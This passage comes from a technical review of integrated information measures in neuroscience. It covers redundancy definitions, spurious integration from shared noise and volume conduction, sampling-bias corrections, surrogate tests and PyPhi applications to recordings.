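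An analyst can calculate these limits for any recording. If the ranges for two conditions, such as waking and sleep, don't overlap, the conditions have the same order under all of these definitions. If the ranges overlap, the order may depend on the definition. CCS can produce negative terms, so its values may fall outside the range.

### Why no definition satisfies every requirement

A better definition of redundancy may not end the dispute. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that no definition can have all three of these properties of mutual information: no term is negative, relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, and a chain rule holds for the target. Under the chain rule, the redundancy about two things equals the redundancy about the first plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known.

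Their proof needs only two fair coins, S1 and S2, as sources. Let X be the exclusive-or of the coins, and let the target be S1 and X together. We can apply the chain rule in either order:

- Starting with S1, the redundancy is zero, because S2 carries no information about S1. Once S1 is known, the source S1 has nothing more to reveal about X, so the redundancy about X is also zero. The total is 0 bits.
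- Starting with X, the redundancy is zero, because neither coin alone carries any information about X. Once X is known, however, either coin determines S1, so both sources carry the same 1 bit. The total is 1 bit.

The target is the same in both cases except for the order of its components, so the three properties cannot all hold. Matthias and colleagues also show that any two of them are compatible, so a definition can drop any one of the three. Williams and Beer's definition, for instance, does not satisfy the chain rule.

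This result applies directly to ΦID, whose targets include the joint future of several units. A related conflict arises with three or more sources. Many researchers want two independent sources to have no redundancy about a target that copies them, which would fix the two-coin case above. Take two fair coins and their exclusive-or as three sources, with all three together as the target. Any two of the sources are independent and determine the third, so by this requirement no two should overlap. Each source carries 1 bit, so without overlap they would carry 3 bits in total, but the target has only 2 bits of entropy. Some redundancy must therefore be positive, or some other term negative.

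*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) and *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) respond to this example by questioning a different assumption, that the terms must add up to the total. Both propose new rules for relating the terms to the total in systems of three variables. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) identifies another conflict, between non-negative terms and a chain rule for sources. Every measure it tests on its counterexample violates at least one requirement. Conflicts that need three sources don't affect revised Φ when the system is divided into two parts, but they limit any extension to more parts.

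### The case for using it anyway

Mediano and colleagues accept that no definition of redundancy is best for every purpose. They compare choosing one to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, where an analyst must also assume something the data don't supply and should check whether the conclusions hold under a different assumption. When they made this check for revised Φ across the 1,053 datasets, the values from the minimum rule and those from CCS had a rank correlation of 0.95. They also point out that the formal result, that whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts double redundancy, doesn't depend on any numerical definition.

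The last point is right, so a negative value does not show a lack of integration. The comparison with priors is less reassuring, because in most Bayesian analyses the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, whereas two definitions of redundancy can give different answers even when the probabilities are known exactly.

The correlation of 0.95 between the two versions of revised Φ also supports a narrower claim than it may seem to. Both include the same whole-minus-sum Φ, which makes their values more similar, and the datasets come from very different systems, which are easier to rank consistently than similar ones. Two states of one brain may differ far less than a brain scan differs from a set of oscillators. To check a comparison between such states, researchers would need to repeat it with both definitions on the same recordings.

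## When do unconnected parts look integrated?

Redundancy can hide integration, but estimates of integrated information can also be well above zero for parts that have no effect on each other. This happens when an outside influence or the recording method correlates the parts' signals. Longer recordings don't remove these false positives. The examples below use exact covariances, as if the analyst had unlimited data.

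### Two unconnected units with shared noise

Suppose that two units each keep 0.8 of their previous value and never affect each other:

X₁(t+1) = 0.8 X₁(t) + ε₁(t)

X₂(t+1) = 0.8 X₂(t) + ε₂(t).

The noise has variance 1 in each unit and a correlation of 0.9 between them, as it might if a third brain area sent input to both. The Lyapunov equation gives the variance v and the covariance c of the units:

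v = 0.64v + 1, so v = 2.778

c = 0.64c + 0.9, so c = 2.5.

Hence det C = 2.778² − 2.5² = 1.466. The partial covariance P is the covariance of the noise, so det P = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The whole carries ½ ln (1.466 / 0.19) = 1.022 nats and each part carries ½ ln 2.778 = 0.511 nats, so whole-minus-sum Φ is 0. Neither unit's past helps to predict the other's future once the other's own past is known. The nearest system without links is therefore the system itself, and geometric Φ (Φ_G) is also 0.

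Stochastic interaction (Φ_SI) is ½ ln (1 / 0.19) = 0.830 nats, which equals the mutual information between the two units' noise. Revised Φ is also positive. One unit's present value has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with the other's next value, which corresponds to −½ ln (1 − 0.72²) = 0.365 nats of mutual information. This is the smallest of the four past-to-future mutual information values, so the minimum rule adds it to a Φ of 0, and revised Φ is 0.365 nats. The units share this information because of their common input, but the correction makes their redundancy look like integration.

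Decoder-based Φ (Φ*) was 0 for the unconnected pair in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* because those units had no memory and so carried no information from past to future. With a memory of 0.8, Φ* is 0.418 nats even though the units are still unconnected, because the decoder wrongly treats their noise as independent.

### How one unit's noise reveals the other's

Whole-minus-sum Φ was 0 only because both units kept the same fraction of their previous values. Suppose instead that unit 1 keeps 0.9 of its previous value and unit 2 keeps none, with the same noise as before, so that unit 2 is pure noise.

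Unit 1 has a variance of 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.263. Of this, 4.263 comes from its own past and 1 from new noise. An observer who sees only unit 1 therefore gets

½ ln (1 + 4.263 / 1) = 0.830 nats

about its past. But unit 2 reveals most of the noise in unit 1. An observer who sees both can subtract the predictable part, which leaves a noise variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and gets

½ ln (1 + 4.263 / 0.19) = 1.577 nats.

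Unit 2 carries no information about its own past, so whole-minus-sum Φ is 1.577 − 0.830 = 0.747 nats. Sound engineers use the same method when they record only the background noise with a second microphone, which has no influence on the singer, and subtract it from the main recording. Φ_G is again 0 for this pair.

If the units have memories a₁ and a₂ and their noise has correlation ρ, the general formula is

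Φ = ½ ln { [1 − ρ² (1 − a₁²)(1 − a₂²) / (1 − a₁a₂)²] / (1 − ρ²) }.

This is zero if the memories are equal or the noise is uncorrelated, and positive otherwise. Even a small difference in memory matters when the noise correlation is high. With memories of 0.8 and 0.7, Φ is 0.100 nats, more than the 0.086 nats of the coupled pair from the earlier sections. Two brain areas are unlikely to have exactly the same memory.

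### Allowing for a hidden source

*Complexity as Causal Information Integration* (Langer and Ay, 2020) proposes a measure that includes the outside source as a hidden variable. Causal information integration (Φ_CII) is the distance from the observed system to the nearest one in which the hidden variable can influence every unit's next state but no unit influences another. Researchers don't have to record the hidden variable, because an algorithm searches for the one that fits best.

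Langer and Ay prefer this measure to Φ_G, which they call Φ_CIS, because Φ_G also counts some systems as unlinked that no hidden source can explain. For example, one unit's new state might influence the other's new state at the same moment. They generated 500 random systems of this kind and tried to reproduce each with a hidden variable. The average distance between the systems and their reproductions was about 0.15, whether the hidden variable had 2 states or 300. Φ_G is 0 for all such systems, so it may miss some internal influence.

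For Gaussian signals, however, the two measures coincide, because a hidden Gaussian source can produce any correlation between the parts' noise. Φ_CII therefore matters mainly for discrete data, and so far it is practical to compute only for small systems. Langer and Ay's largest example had five binary units. The algorithm can also stop at a local minimum, so they ran it from up to 100 random starting points.

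If there is no outside source, both measures underestimate integration because they attribute part of the real links' effect to one. Langer and Ay prove that Φ_CII never exceeds the value an analyst would get by recording the source. In the coupled pair with independent noise, where Φ_SI measures the links correctly, Φ_G is only slightly too low, at 0.206 nats compared with 0.211 for Φ_SI.

### One source on several electrodes

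The electric field of an active patch of brain spreads through the head and reaches many electrodes at once. This effect, called volume conduction, mixes the signals before anyone records them.

Take two independent sources, S₁ and S₂, each with variance 1. S₁ has a memory of 0.9 and S₂ has none. One electrode records S₁ + S₂ and the other records S₁ − S₂. Each electrode has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 0.9 with its own next value, so the correlation is 0.45 and each carries

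−½ ln (1 − 0.45²) = 0.113 nats.

Adding and subtracting the two recordings recovers the sources, so the pair of electrodes carries the same information as the pair of sources:

−½ ln (1 − 0.9²) = 0.830 nats.

Whole-minus-sum Φ is 0.830 − 2 × 0.113 = 0.604 nats. With the sources themselves as the units, it would be 0.

Φ_G fails here too, with a value of 0.273 nats. The best prediction of either electrode's next value is 0.45 times its own present value plus 0.45 times the other's. This is the coupled pair's equation with 0.45 in place of 0.4 and a noise correlation of −0.68. If the signals are Gaussian, two units that really had these connections and this noise would produce the same statistics at every lag, so no measure computed from the electrodes alone can distinguish the two cases.

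The table compares the three examples, in nats. The correct value is 0 throughout.

| Measure | Shared noise, memories 0.8 and 0.8 | Shared noise, memories 0.9 and 0 | Mixed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 0 | 0.747 | 0.604 |
| Stochastic interaction (Φ_SI) | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.604 |
| Decoder-based Φ (Φ*) | 0.418 | 0.747 | 0.604 |
| Revised Φ, minimum rule | 0.365 | 0.747 | 0.717 |
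| Integrated synergy (ψ), Gaussian rule | 0.511 | 0 | 0.571 |
| Geometric Φ (Φ_G) | 0 | 0 | 0.273 |
| Causal density | 0 | 0 | 0.146 |

Comparing two conditions may not cancel the error, even if the mixing stays the same. If the amplitude of S₁ doubles, the information in the whole remains 0.830 nats, but the information in each electrode rises to 0.365 nats, so Φ falls from 0.604 to 0.100. A change in the strength of one source would look like a large loss of integration.

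Trujillo, Stanfield and Vela (2017), in *The Effect of Electroencephalogram (EEG) Reference Choice on Information-Theoretic Measures*, examined how much dependence mixing might create in real recordings. They recorded 72 EEG channels from 22 resting students and subtracted the channels' joint entropy from the sum of their individual entropies. Φ_SI exceeds whole-minus-sum Φ by this amount when every channel is a separate part. They then split the signals into components that were as independent as possible, took each component from a different stretch of the recording to destroy any remaining relationship, and mixed them back into scalp signals.

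At 4 to 13 Hz, with electrodes behind the ears as the reference, the remixed signals scored 189 bits and the real ones 198 when the students' eyes were closed. When the students opened their eyes, both scores fell by similar amounts, the real one by 13 bits and the remixed one by 14.

These figures probably overstate the role of volume conduction, because the decomposition tends to attribute any stable correlation between channels at a single moment to mixing, even if real links between brain areas caused it. The measure also involves no lag, so the result does not show how much of a time-delayed Φ comes from mixing, only that Φ_SI from scalp EEG could be high without any links between sources.

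### Re-referencing and source reconstruction

An electrode records a difference in voltage between two places, so activity at a common reference electrode appears in every channel. *Assessing Granger Causality in Electrophysiological Data* writes two such channels as X₁ − R and X₂ − R, where R is the activity at the reference. Subtracting one from the other leaves X₁ − X₂, without R. But if two of these differences share an electrode, as X₁ − X₂ and X₂ − X₃ do, the signal at that electrode is in both. A distant source also remains in the difference if its field differs between the two electrodes.

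The Laplacian transformation instead compares each electrode with those around it to estimate the current flowing through the scalp at that point. In the same recordings, it lowered Trujillo and colleagues' score from 198 to 157 bits, and the score for the remixed signals from 189 to 138. They also simulated 40 sources in two clusters at the back of the head, among 148 background sources. The scalp scores reflected changes in the dependence between sources only when it was fairly high, and were most accurate with the Laplacian. The transformation therefore reduces mixing but does not eliminate it, and it can also weaken real widespread activity.

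Source reconstruction uses a model of the head to estimate which activity inside the brain produced the scalp signals. The model adds anatomical information that the signals lack, so the method can favour two separate sources over a coupled pair. However, 72 electrodes cannot determine the activity at thousands of locations. The estimate for each location is a weighted combination of the same electrode signals, and estimates for neighbouring locations still contain some of each other's activity.

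### Units missing from the recording

Φ_G handled the shared noise correctly because the noise reached both units in the same time step and had no memory. An unrecorded unit need not behave so conveniently. Suppose that a hidden unit H produces fresh noise at every step, which reaches unit 1 after one step and unit 2 after two:

X₁(t+1) = H(t) + ε₁(t)

X₂(t+1) = H(t−1) + ε₂(t).

Two units receive the same input H, but unit 1 receives it one step earlier. H and the units' private noises are independent and each have variance 1, so unit 1's present value has a correlation of 0.5 with unit 2's next value. Whole-minus-sum Φ and Φ_G are both −½ ln (1 − 0.5²) = 0.144 nats, although neither unit affects the other.

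A hidden source can make unconnected units look integrated when measured by Φ_G, even if its signal reaches both units at once. Each unit is then a noisy copy of the source, and two noisy copies give a better estimate of it than one. As a result, each unit's present value improves the prediction of the other's next value, by 0.044 nats if the signal has a variance of 1 and a memory of 0.9.

Measurement noise has a similar effect. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* lists unequal signal-to-noise ratios among the causes of spurious connectivity, along with common references, volume conduction and unobserved inputs. Suppose the recording adds independent noise of variance 1 to unit 1 alone in the pair with shared noise and equal memories. Unit 2 now helps to predict unit 1, because it resembles unit 1 and its recording is clean.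 The apparent transfer is 0.053 nats, and Φ_G becomes positive.

State-space models address this by modeling the system separately from its recording. The analyst fits a set of hidden states that evolve over time and a rule for how they appear in each noisy channel, then measures integration between the hidden states. In the last example, the correct model would recover two states with no link between them. But the analyst has to choose how many hidden states to include, and different sets of states can fit the data equally well. A model of two separate sources fits the recordings from the two mixed electrodes exactly as well as a model of a coupled pair does.

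The integrated information decomposition (ΦID) does not solve the problem either. In their 2021 preprint, Mediano and colleagues note that recordings with many unobserved variables often violate the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant about the past. They leave the effect of those variables on the decomposition to future work.

### Slow recordings and averaged regions

Taking fewer samples does not by itself create a link. If each unit depends only on its own past, the same is true when only every second sample is kept, and Φ_G stays at 0. However, many slow recordings average the signal instead of skipping samples. A functional MRI signal, for example, follows changes in blood flow that last several seconds.

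Averaging can create a false link between units that share noise. This happens to the pair with memories of 0.9 and 0 when every two successive samples are replaced with their average. Unit 1's next average depends on its value at the end of the present interval, which can be estimated only roughly from its own present average. Unit 2's average improves the estimate because it contains some of the noise that moved unit 1 during the interval. Including it improves the prediction by 0.028 nats, so Φ_G, which was correctly zero before averaging, becomes positive.

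Averaging over space causes mixing if the analyst's regions don't match the brain's own divisions. Suppose the two independent sources from before, with memories of 0.9 and 0, are neighbouring areas. The analyst draws the border slightly wrong, so one region's signal is 0.8 S₁ + 0.2 S₂ and the other's is 0.2 S₁ + 0.8 S₂. Whole-minus-sum Φ is then 0.197 nats, more than twice the value for the coupled pair. A finer division of the brain reduces this error but increases the number of channels.

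### Is the shared noise really external?

So far, the correlated noise has come from outside the units. But apparent shared noise in a recording may also come from real coupling between the units that is faster than the sampling.

Recording the coupled pair with independent noise only every tenth step shows how this happens. The best prediction of each unit then uses just 0.4 × 0.8⁹ = 0.054 of each present value, instead of 0.4. The effects of the coupling during the nine missing steps all end up in the prediction errors, which have a correlation of 0.47 between the units. The recording therefore looks like two nearly unconnected units with a common input. Φ_SI detects the integration, with a value of 0.125 nats, but Φ_G almost completely misses it because Φ_G can't exceed the information that the whole carries over ten steps, which is 0.006 nats.

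Mediano and colleagues conclude that Φ_SI mostly reflects noise correlation, which they picture as coming from a common source. If the correlation comes from fast coupling instead, Φ_SI's sensitivity to it is an advantage. Langer and Ay describe a similar dispute over whether integrated information should never exceed the information in the whole. Shun-ichi Amari argued that outside influences can correlate the units' new states, and the limit prevents a measure from counting that correlation as integration. Kanwal and colleagues replied that links inside the system can also produce such correlation, and gave an example with no outside source in which the links' effect exceeds the limit. Langer and Ay conclude that the choice of measure depends on what is known about the system and its surroundings. Faster sampling can help, because it moves the effect of real coupling from the prediction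 error into the prediction, but no recording can show that all the remaining correlation is external.

If stimulating one unit changes another, a common input can't explain the response, which is evidence that passive recording can't provide. Mediano and colleagues likewise note that ΦID's terms describe prediction in observational data and can describe causation only in data from interventions. But *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* calls it "technically extremely demanding" to put real neurons into chosen states by stimulating some and silencing others. A response may also travel through an unrecorded unit, so it does not prove a direct link. Scalp recordings also remain mixed, because the signal from a single stimulated source still reaches several electrodes at once.

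## How much of an estimate comes from having too little data?

False positives from shared input or mixed signals persist however long the recording is. A short recording adds a separate error, because even independent channels correlate slightly by chance.

### Why chance correlations don't cancel

Suppose an analyst draws N independent samples of two independent Gaussian variables. The true correlation is 0, but the sample correlation r varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The estimated mutual information is −½ ln (1 − r²), or roughly r²/2 when r is small. Because r is squared, a chance correlation of −0.07 raises the estimate as much as one of +0.07. The average of r² is about 1/N, so the average estimate is about 1/(2N) nats, although the true mutual information is 0.

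With p variables on one side and q on the other, there are pq such correlations. A linear change of coordinates can make the variables on each side uncorrelated with one another without affecting the mutual information. The estimate is then close to half the sum of the pq squared correlations, which gives

bias ≈ pq / 2N nats.

Averaging over many people makes the result more precise but does not remove this bias, because every person's estimate is too high by about the same amount.

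The upward bias from counting discrete states has a similar formula. Ince and colleagues give its leading term as (S − 1)(R − 1)/(2N) nats if all transitions between S earlier states and R later states are possible. With the 256 joint states of eight binary channels, even a million independent samples leave a bias of about 0.033 nats, compared with 0.00003 nats for eight Gaussian channels.

### The bias of Φ for white noise

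Now take n independent channels of white noise, with k of them in one part and n − k in the other. The whole compares n past values with n future values, so its bias is n²/2N. The parts have biases of k²/2N and (n − k)²/2N. Subtracting them gives the bias of whole-minus-sum Φ:

[n² − k² − (n − k)²] / 2N = k(n − k) / N.

For 8 channels split into two groups of four and 200 samples, the bias is 16/200 = 0.08 nats, almost as much as the true Φ of the coupled pair from the earlier sections (0.086 nats). For 64 channels split in half and 5,000 samples, it is 0.20 nats. The longer recording has the larger bias because the bias grows with the square of the number of channels.

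Cutting off a single channel gives a much smaller bias, 0.035 nats for the 8 channels and 0.013 for the 64. The partition search already favours uneven cuts, and this smaller bias means it tends to select them even in pure noise. Among these cuts, it also tends to select the one with the lowest chance error. Both tendencies lower the bias of the reported Φ, but the partition the search returns is meaningless.

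Other measures have larger biases than Φ. Stochastic interaction (Φ_SI) adds to Φ the mutual information between the parts at a single moment. The estimate of this term has a bias of k(n − k)/2N, so the total bias is one and a half times that of Φ. Revised Φ with the minimum rule adds to Φ the smallest of four information estimates. In the 8-channel example, each of these estimates is 0.04 nats on average, so revised Φ has a bias between 0.08 and 0.12 nats.

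### Signals with memory

These formulas assume independent samples, but successive samples of a brain signal are correlated. We derive the result below to first order, and no published source gives it. Suppose that each of n independent channels equals φ times its previous value plus white noise, and that the lag is one sample. Since Φ equals Φ_SI minus the mutual information between the parts at one moment, we can find the bias of each term separately.

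Φ_SI measures how much better a model predicts the next state when it allows links between the parts. The linked model has k(n − k) extra coefficients in each direction and k(n − k) extra noise covariances, for a total of 3k(n − k) extra parameters. By chance, each one improves the fit by 1/(2N) on average. Memory doesn't change this, because the prediction errors are new at every step. The bias of Φ_SI is therefore 3k(n − k)/(2N) for any φ.

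Memory does affect the mutual information at one moment. Two slow signals can drift in the same direction for a long time by coincidence, so their sample correlation varies more. Its variance is the sum of φ²ʰ over all positive and negative time differences of h steps, divided by N:

(1/N) × (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²).

With φ = 0.9, the factor after 1/N is about 9.5, so 200 samples determine the correlation only as well as 21 independent ones would. Subtracting the two biases gives

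bias of Φ ≈ [k(n − k) / 2N] × [3 − (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²)].

This is zero when φ² = ½ (φ ≈ 0.71) and negative for stronger memory. The table shows the biases in nats for 8 channels, 200 samples and an even cut.

| Memory φ | Φ_SI | Information between parts at one moment | Whole-minus-sum Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.040 | +0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.067 | +0.053 |
| 0.7 | 0.120 | 0.117 | +0.003 |
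| 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.182 | −0.062 |
| 0.9 | 0.120 | 0.381 | −0.261 |

The last row probably understates the effect, because a first-order formula is rough when the effective sample size is only 21. At lags of more than one sample, the prediction errors overlap in time, so the bias of Φ_SI also grows with memory.

When memory is strong (φ above about 0.71), cuts that split the channels evenly have the most negative bias, so the partition search tends to select them instead of the single-channel cuts it tends to select when memory is weaker.

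Memory can also distort a comparison between two recordings of equal length. Suppose a person's brain activity slows during sleep, so that φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. According to the table, the estimate of Φ would fall by 0.31 nats even if the channels were independent in both states. Sampling faster wouldn't help. Doubling the sampling rate in the last row yields 400 samples but raises φ to 0.95, so the samples are still equivalent to only 21 independent ones.

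### Correcting the bias

If the samples are independent and Gaussian, an analyst can calculate the bias and subtract it. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, start from the bias of the entropy of d variables,

½ Σ ln (1 − j/N), with j running from 1 to d.

The printed formula omits the factor ½ required by the paper's definition of entropy. Mutual information is the sum of the two sides' entropies minus their joint entropy, so its bias follows from the entropy biases and is pq/2N to first order. This correction does not depend on the true mutual information. For a fixed partition, applying it to the whole and to each part corrects whole-minus-sum Φ.

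Synergy and redundancy are harder to correct, because the formula gives the bias of the total but not each term's share of it. Venkatesh and colleagues work with two sources and a target, and use "union information" to mean everything in the total except the synergy. They assume that chance inflates the union information by the same percentage as the total.

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found that sampling bias does not inflate union information and synergy by the same percentage. Union information depends on the target's relationship with each source separately, while synergy depends on the target and both sources together, which takes more parameters to describe. Most of the bias is therefore in the synergy. Reducing both by the same percentage removes too much from the union information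 and leaves synergy and redundancy too high. In their simulations, the remaining error was as large as 30–40% of the true total.

Lorenz and colleagues propose two other ways to estimate the bias. The resampling correction fits a Gaussian distribution to the data, draws new datasets of the same size from it, and measures how far their average estimate exceeds the fitted distribution's value. The shuffle correction pairs the sources with randomly chosen target values, so any information left must be due to chance. Lorenz and colleagues average the two corrections because they tend to err in opposite directions for synergy and redundancy. When the two sources and the target had d dimensions each, the average was reliable if N exceeded 4 × 3d, or four samples per dimension.

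The correction can reverse a conclusion. In recordings of 6,209 pairs of neurons from the auditory cortex of mice, with about 140 trials per session, synergy about the loudness of a sound was higher than redundancy before correction and lower after it. Lorenz and colleagues also analysed magnetic recordings (MEG) from just before people saw a stimulus, when brain activity can't yet carry information about it. The uncorrected estimates were clearly positive and the corrected ones close to zero. This is strong evidence for the correction, because the true value in these real recordings was known to be zero.

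Repeating the decomposition on dozens of resampled datasets used to be impractical for large recordings, because each dataset required a slow numerical search. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, replace the search with an explicit formula. This made Lorenz and colleagues' bias correction feasible for functional MRI responses to natural images, though the formula itself doesn't reduce the bias. The full analysis took 14.5 minutes instead of a projected 21 days.

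The sources were the left and right primary visual cortex, and the target was a later visual area, hV4, in one hemisphere. The table gives averages over eight participants with the left hV4 as the target.

| | Uncorrected (bits) | Corrected (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Total information | 242.2 | 115.1 |
| Synergy | 73.4 | 23.6 |

Chance thus accounted for more than half of the total and about two thirds of the synergy. When Sheelo and colleagues shuffled the target responses, the uncorrected total was still 127.2 bits, almost exactly what the correction had removed from the real data. The first-order formula, pq/2N, gives only about 105 bits because it underestimates the bias when N is only about three times the number of dimensions.

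The corrected values are also uncertain. Each participant saw 8,779 to 9,841 images, but the analyses had at least 2,813 dimensions, so four samples per dimension would have required more than 11,000 images. Correction left errors of about 1 bit per term in the shuffled data. Sheelo and colleagues present the analysis as a demonstration of speed and say that the correction still needs validation at this scale.

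The formulas for the bias also assume independent samples, which is a problem when the samples are successive moments of a recording. For the slow signals with φ = 0.9, subtracting the white-noise bias of 0.08 nats would change the average estimate from −0.26 to −0.34, further from the true value of 0. Ince and colleagues describe quadratic extrapolation, which doesn't use a fixed formula. The analyst recomputes the estimate on halves and quarters of the data, fits the curve a/N + b/N² to the change, and extends it to infinite N. If the halves and quarters are continuous segments, they would preserve most of the dependence between successive samples. But Lorenz and colleagues found that the method works poorly for Gaussian information in many dimensions, where the bias doesn't follow such a simple curve.

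### What surrogate recordings can test

Another approach is to compare the estimate with estimates from surrogates, altered copies of the recording that lack the property of interest. If 20 of 999 surrogates score at least as high as the original, the p-value is (20 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.021. The surrogates are as long as the original, so their estimates share most of its bias. Ince and colleagues advise using uncorrected estimates for these tests, because corrections add random error and make real effects harder to detect.

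What a low p-value means depends on how the analyst made the surrogates.

| Alteration | What remains | Hypothesis tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the time points, in the same order for all channels | Correlations at a single moment | The past carries no information about the future |
| Shuffle each channel separately | Each channel's distribution of values | The channels are independent and have no memory |
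| Shift one part in time relative to the other | The dynamics within each part | The parts are independent of each other |
| Randomise the phases of each channel separately | Each channel's power spectrum | The channels are independent, linear and Gaussian |
| Randomise the phases of all channels by the same amounts | All power spectra and cross-spectra | The recording as a whole is linear and Gaussian |

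Shuffling is a poor test of integration because it destroys memory. The slow channels with φ = 0.9 have an average Φ of about −0.26 nats, while their shuffled copies average +0.08. An analyst comparing the two would find significantly less integration than expected by chance, although there is none in either case.

Time-shifted surrogates avoid this mistake. The analyst shifts one part's signals by a random interval and wraps the end of the recording around to the beginning. This preserves each part's memory and internal links but removes the relationship between the parts. The shift has to be longer than the signals' memory, which limits the number of useful surrogates. A 60-second recording with a 5-second memory allows only about a dozen clearly different shifts. The recording also has to be stationary, because a slow trend common to both parts would disappear from the surrogates and look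 like a real link.

Phase randomisation breaks each signal down into sine waves, shifts each wave by a random amount, and adds them up again. The strength of each wave stays the same, so each channel keeps its autocorrelation. Using different shifts in each channel removes the links between channels, while using the same shifts in every channel preserves all the lagged covariances. Gaussian estimates of Φ depend only on those covariances, so surrogates made with the same shifts have the same Φ as the original, apart from small effects at the ends of the recording. These surrogates can show whether a nonlinear estimator is picking up structure that covariances miss, but they can't test whether the Gaussian Φ is above chance.

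The partition search complicates all these tests. If the analyst reports the lowest Φ over many partitions, they need to repeat the search for each surrogate, because the minimum over partitions has a different distribution from the value at a fixed partition. Alternatively, the analyst can choose the partition using one half of the recording and test it on the other half with time-shifted surrogates.

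Even a well-designed test can't separate a real link from shared noise, because time-shifting removes both.

### Comparing conditions with different total information

Surrogates can show that an estimate is above chance in each of two conditions, but not whether the difference between the estimates reflects a change in how the parts interact. If the signals are noisier in one condition, the total information is lower there, and synergy and redundancy usually are too. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) shows that dividing each term by the total, as researchers often do, doesn't remove this effect.

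In their example, two sources each have a variance of 20 and a covariance of 10, and the target is half the sum of the sources plus noise of variance g. Only g changes. With the minimum rule for redundancy, the terms are

total = ½ ln (1 + 15/g)

redundancy = ½ ln [(15 + g) / (3.75 + g)]

synergy = ½ ln (1 + 3.75/g).

| Noise variance g | Total (nats) | Synergy, share of total | Redundancy, share of total | Synergy minus redundancy, share of total |
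|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 56% | 44% | +12% |
| 10 | 0.458 | 35% | 65% | −30% |
| 100 | 0.070 | 26% | 74% | −47% |

More noise turns a mostly synergistic system into a mostly redundant one, even though the sources contribute to the target in exactly the same way. The last column is the whole minus the sum of its parts, and its sign changes with the noise even after dividing by the total. The shares change because the terms grow at different rates. As the noise approaches zero, the two sources together determine the target completely and the total grows without limit. Each source alone still leaves some uncertainty, so redundancy stays finite and the growth must come from synergy.

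Liardi and colleagues instead compare a system with random systems that have the same total information. The method, which they call NuMIT, has four steps:

1. Calculate the total information and its terms for the system of interest.
2. Generate a random system by drawing its connection weights and covariance matrices from standard distributions, then adjust its noise until its total matches.
3. Calculate the terms for the random system, and repeat for many such systems.
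4. Report the proportion of random systems with a lower value of each term.

A synergy score of 0.9 means that the system has more synergy than 90% of random systems with the same total. To adjust the noise, we solve for the value of g at which the determinant of the target's covariance, divided by the determinant of the noise covariance, equals e raised to twice the total. The published equation has a minus sign in the exponent, which contradicts the paper's formula for the total. In three test systems, designed to be mostly redundant, mostly unique and mostly synergistic, the scores hardly changed when the noise variance increased a hundredfold.

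They then applied the method to MEG recordings of people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. They repeatedly chose ten brain regions, split them into two groups, and decomposed the information that the groups' past carried about their joint future. The total and all its terms were lower with the drugs than with a placebo. Dividing the terms by the total left few significant differences, and these weren't consistent across the drugs. Relative to random systems with the same total information, synergy was higher and redundancy lower with all three drugs than with a placebo. Whether the drugs appear to raise or lower synergy therefore depends on whether one accounts for the total information.

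NuMIT also brought two definitions of redundancy, the minimum rule and common change in surprisal (CCS), into closer agreement. For psilocybin's effect on synergy, the correlation between their results rose from −0.44 to 0.79. The correlation rose for both synergy and redundancy with every drug, but the increase was statistically significant in only three of the six comparisons.

The scores depend on which random systems the analyst generates. Liardi and colleagues draw connection weights independently from a normal distribution, whereas brains have clusters of strongly linked regions. They acknowledge that nobody knows what a biologically realistic null model would be. A high score could therefore reflect a feature that all brains share and random systems lack. This matters less when comparing two states of the same brain.

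Matching the total doesn't remove sampling bias either. The terms for the random systems come directly from their matrices, as if from unlimited data, while those for the brain come from a finite recording. Limited data inflates synergy more than the other terms. This bias may be small with ten regions at a time, but with many channels or short recordings it could raise the synergy score by itself. To avoid this, an analyst could simulate a recording of the same length from each random system, match the estimated totals instead of the exact ones, and compute the terms from the simulated data.

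## Can the theory's own Φ be computed from recordings?

The measures discussed so far leave out most of the theory's formalism. Some researchers have instead reduced a recording to a few binary (on/off) units and run the theory's own algorithm on them. The software for this is *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018), a Python package for systems of binary units that change state in discrete steps.

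PyPhi needs a transition probability matrix, a table of the probability of each next state given each present state. Three studies have estimated one from recordings. Nemirovsky, Popiel and colleagues (2023) scanned 17 people under the anaesthetic propofol (*An implementation of integrated information theory in resting-state fMRI*). Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021) used electrical signals from the brains of 13 fruit flies under isoflurane (*Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal*). Onoda (2026) used neuron spikes from mice and rats (*Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*).

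| | Nemirovsky and colleagues | Leung and colleagues | Onoda, mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 brain regions | 4 electrode channels | 4 layers of the visual cortex |
| A unit is on if | its signal is above its mean | its voltage is above its median | any of its neurons fires |
| Time step | 2 seconds | 4 milliseconds | 10 to 100 milliseconds |
| Possible states | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Data per condition | 245 samples per person | 8 segments of 2,250 samples per fly | about 75 minutes awake per mouse |
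| Version of the theory | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

### Filling the table

The number of units is small because the computing time for version 3.0 grows in proportion to n × 53ⁿ. Going from five units to six multiplies the time by about 64.

A threshold then turns each signal into a series of ons and offs. Leung and colleagues chose the median so that every channel would be on half the time, both during wakefulness and under anaesthesia. A threshold discards the size of each change, but finer levels require more computation. *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* extends PyPhi to units with more than two states, and with three levels per region, the fMRI study would have had 243 states instead of 32.

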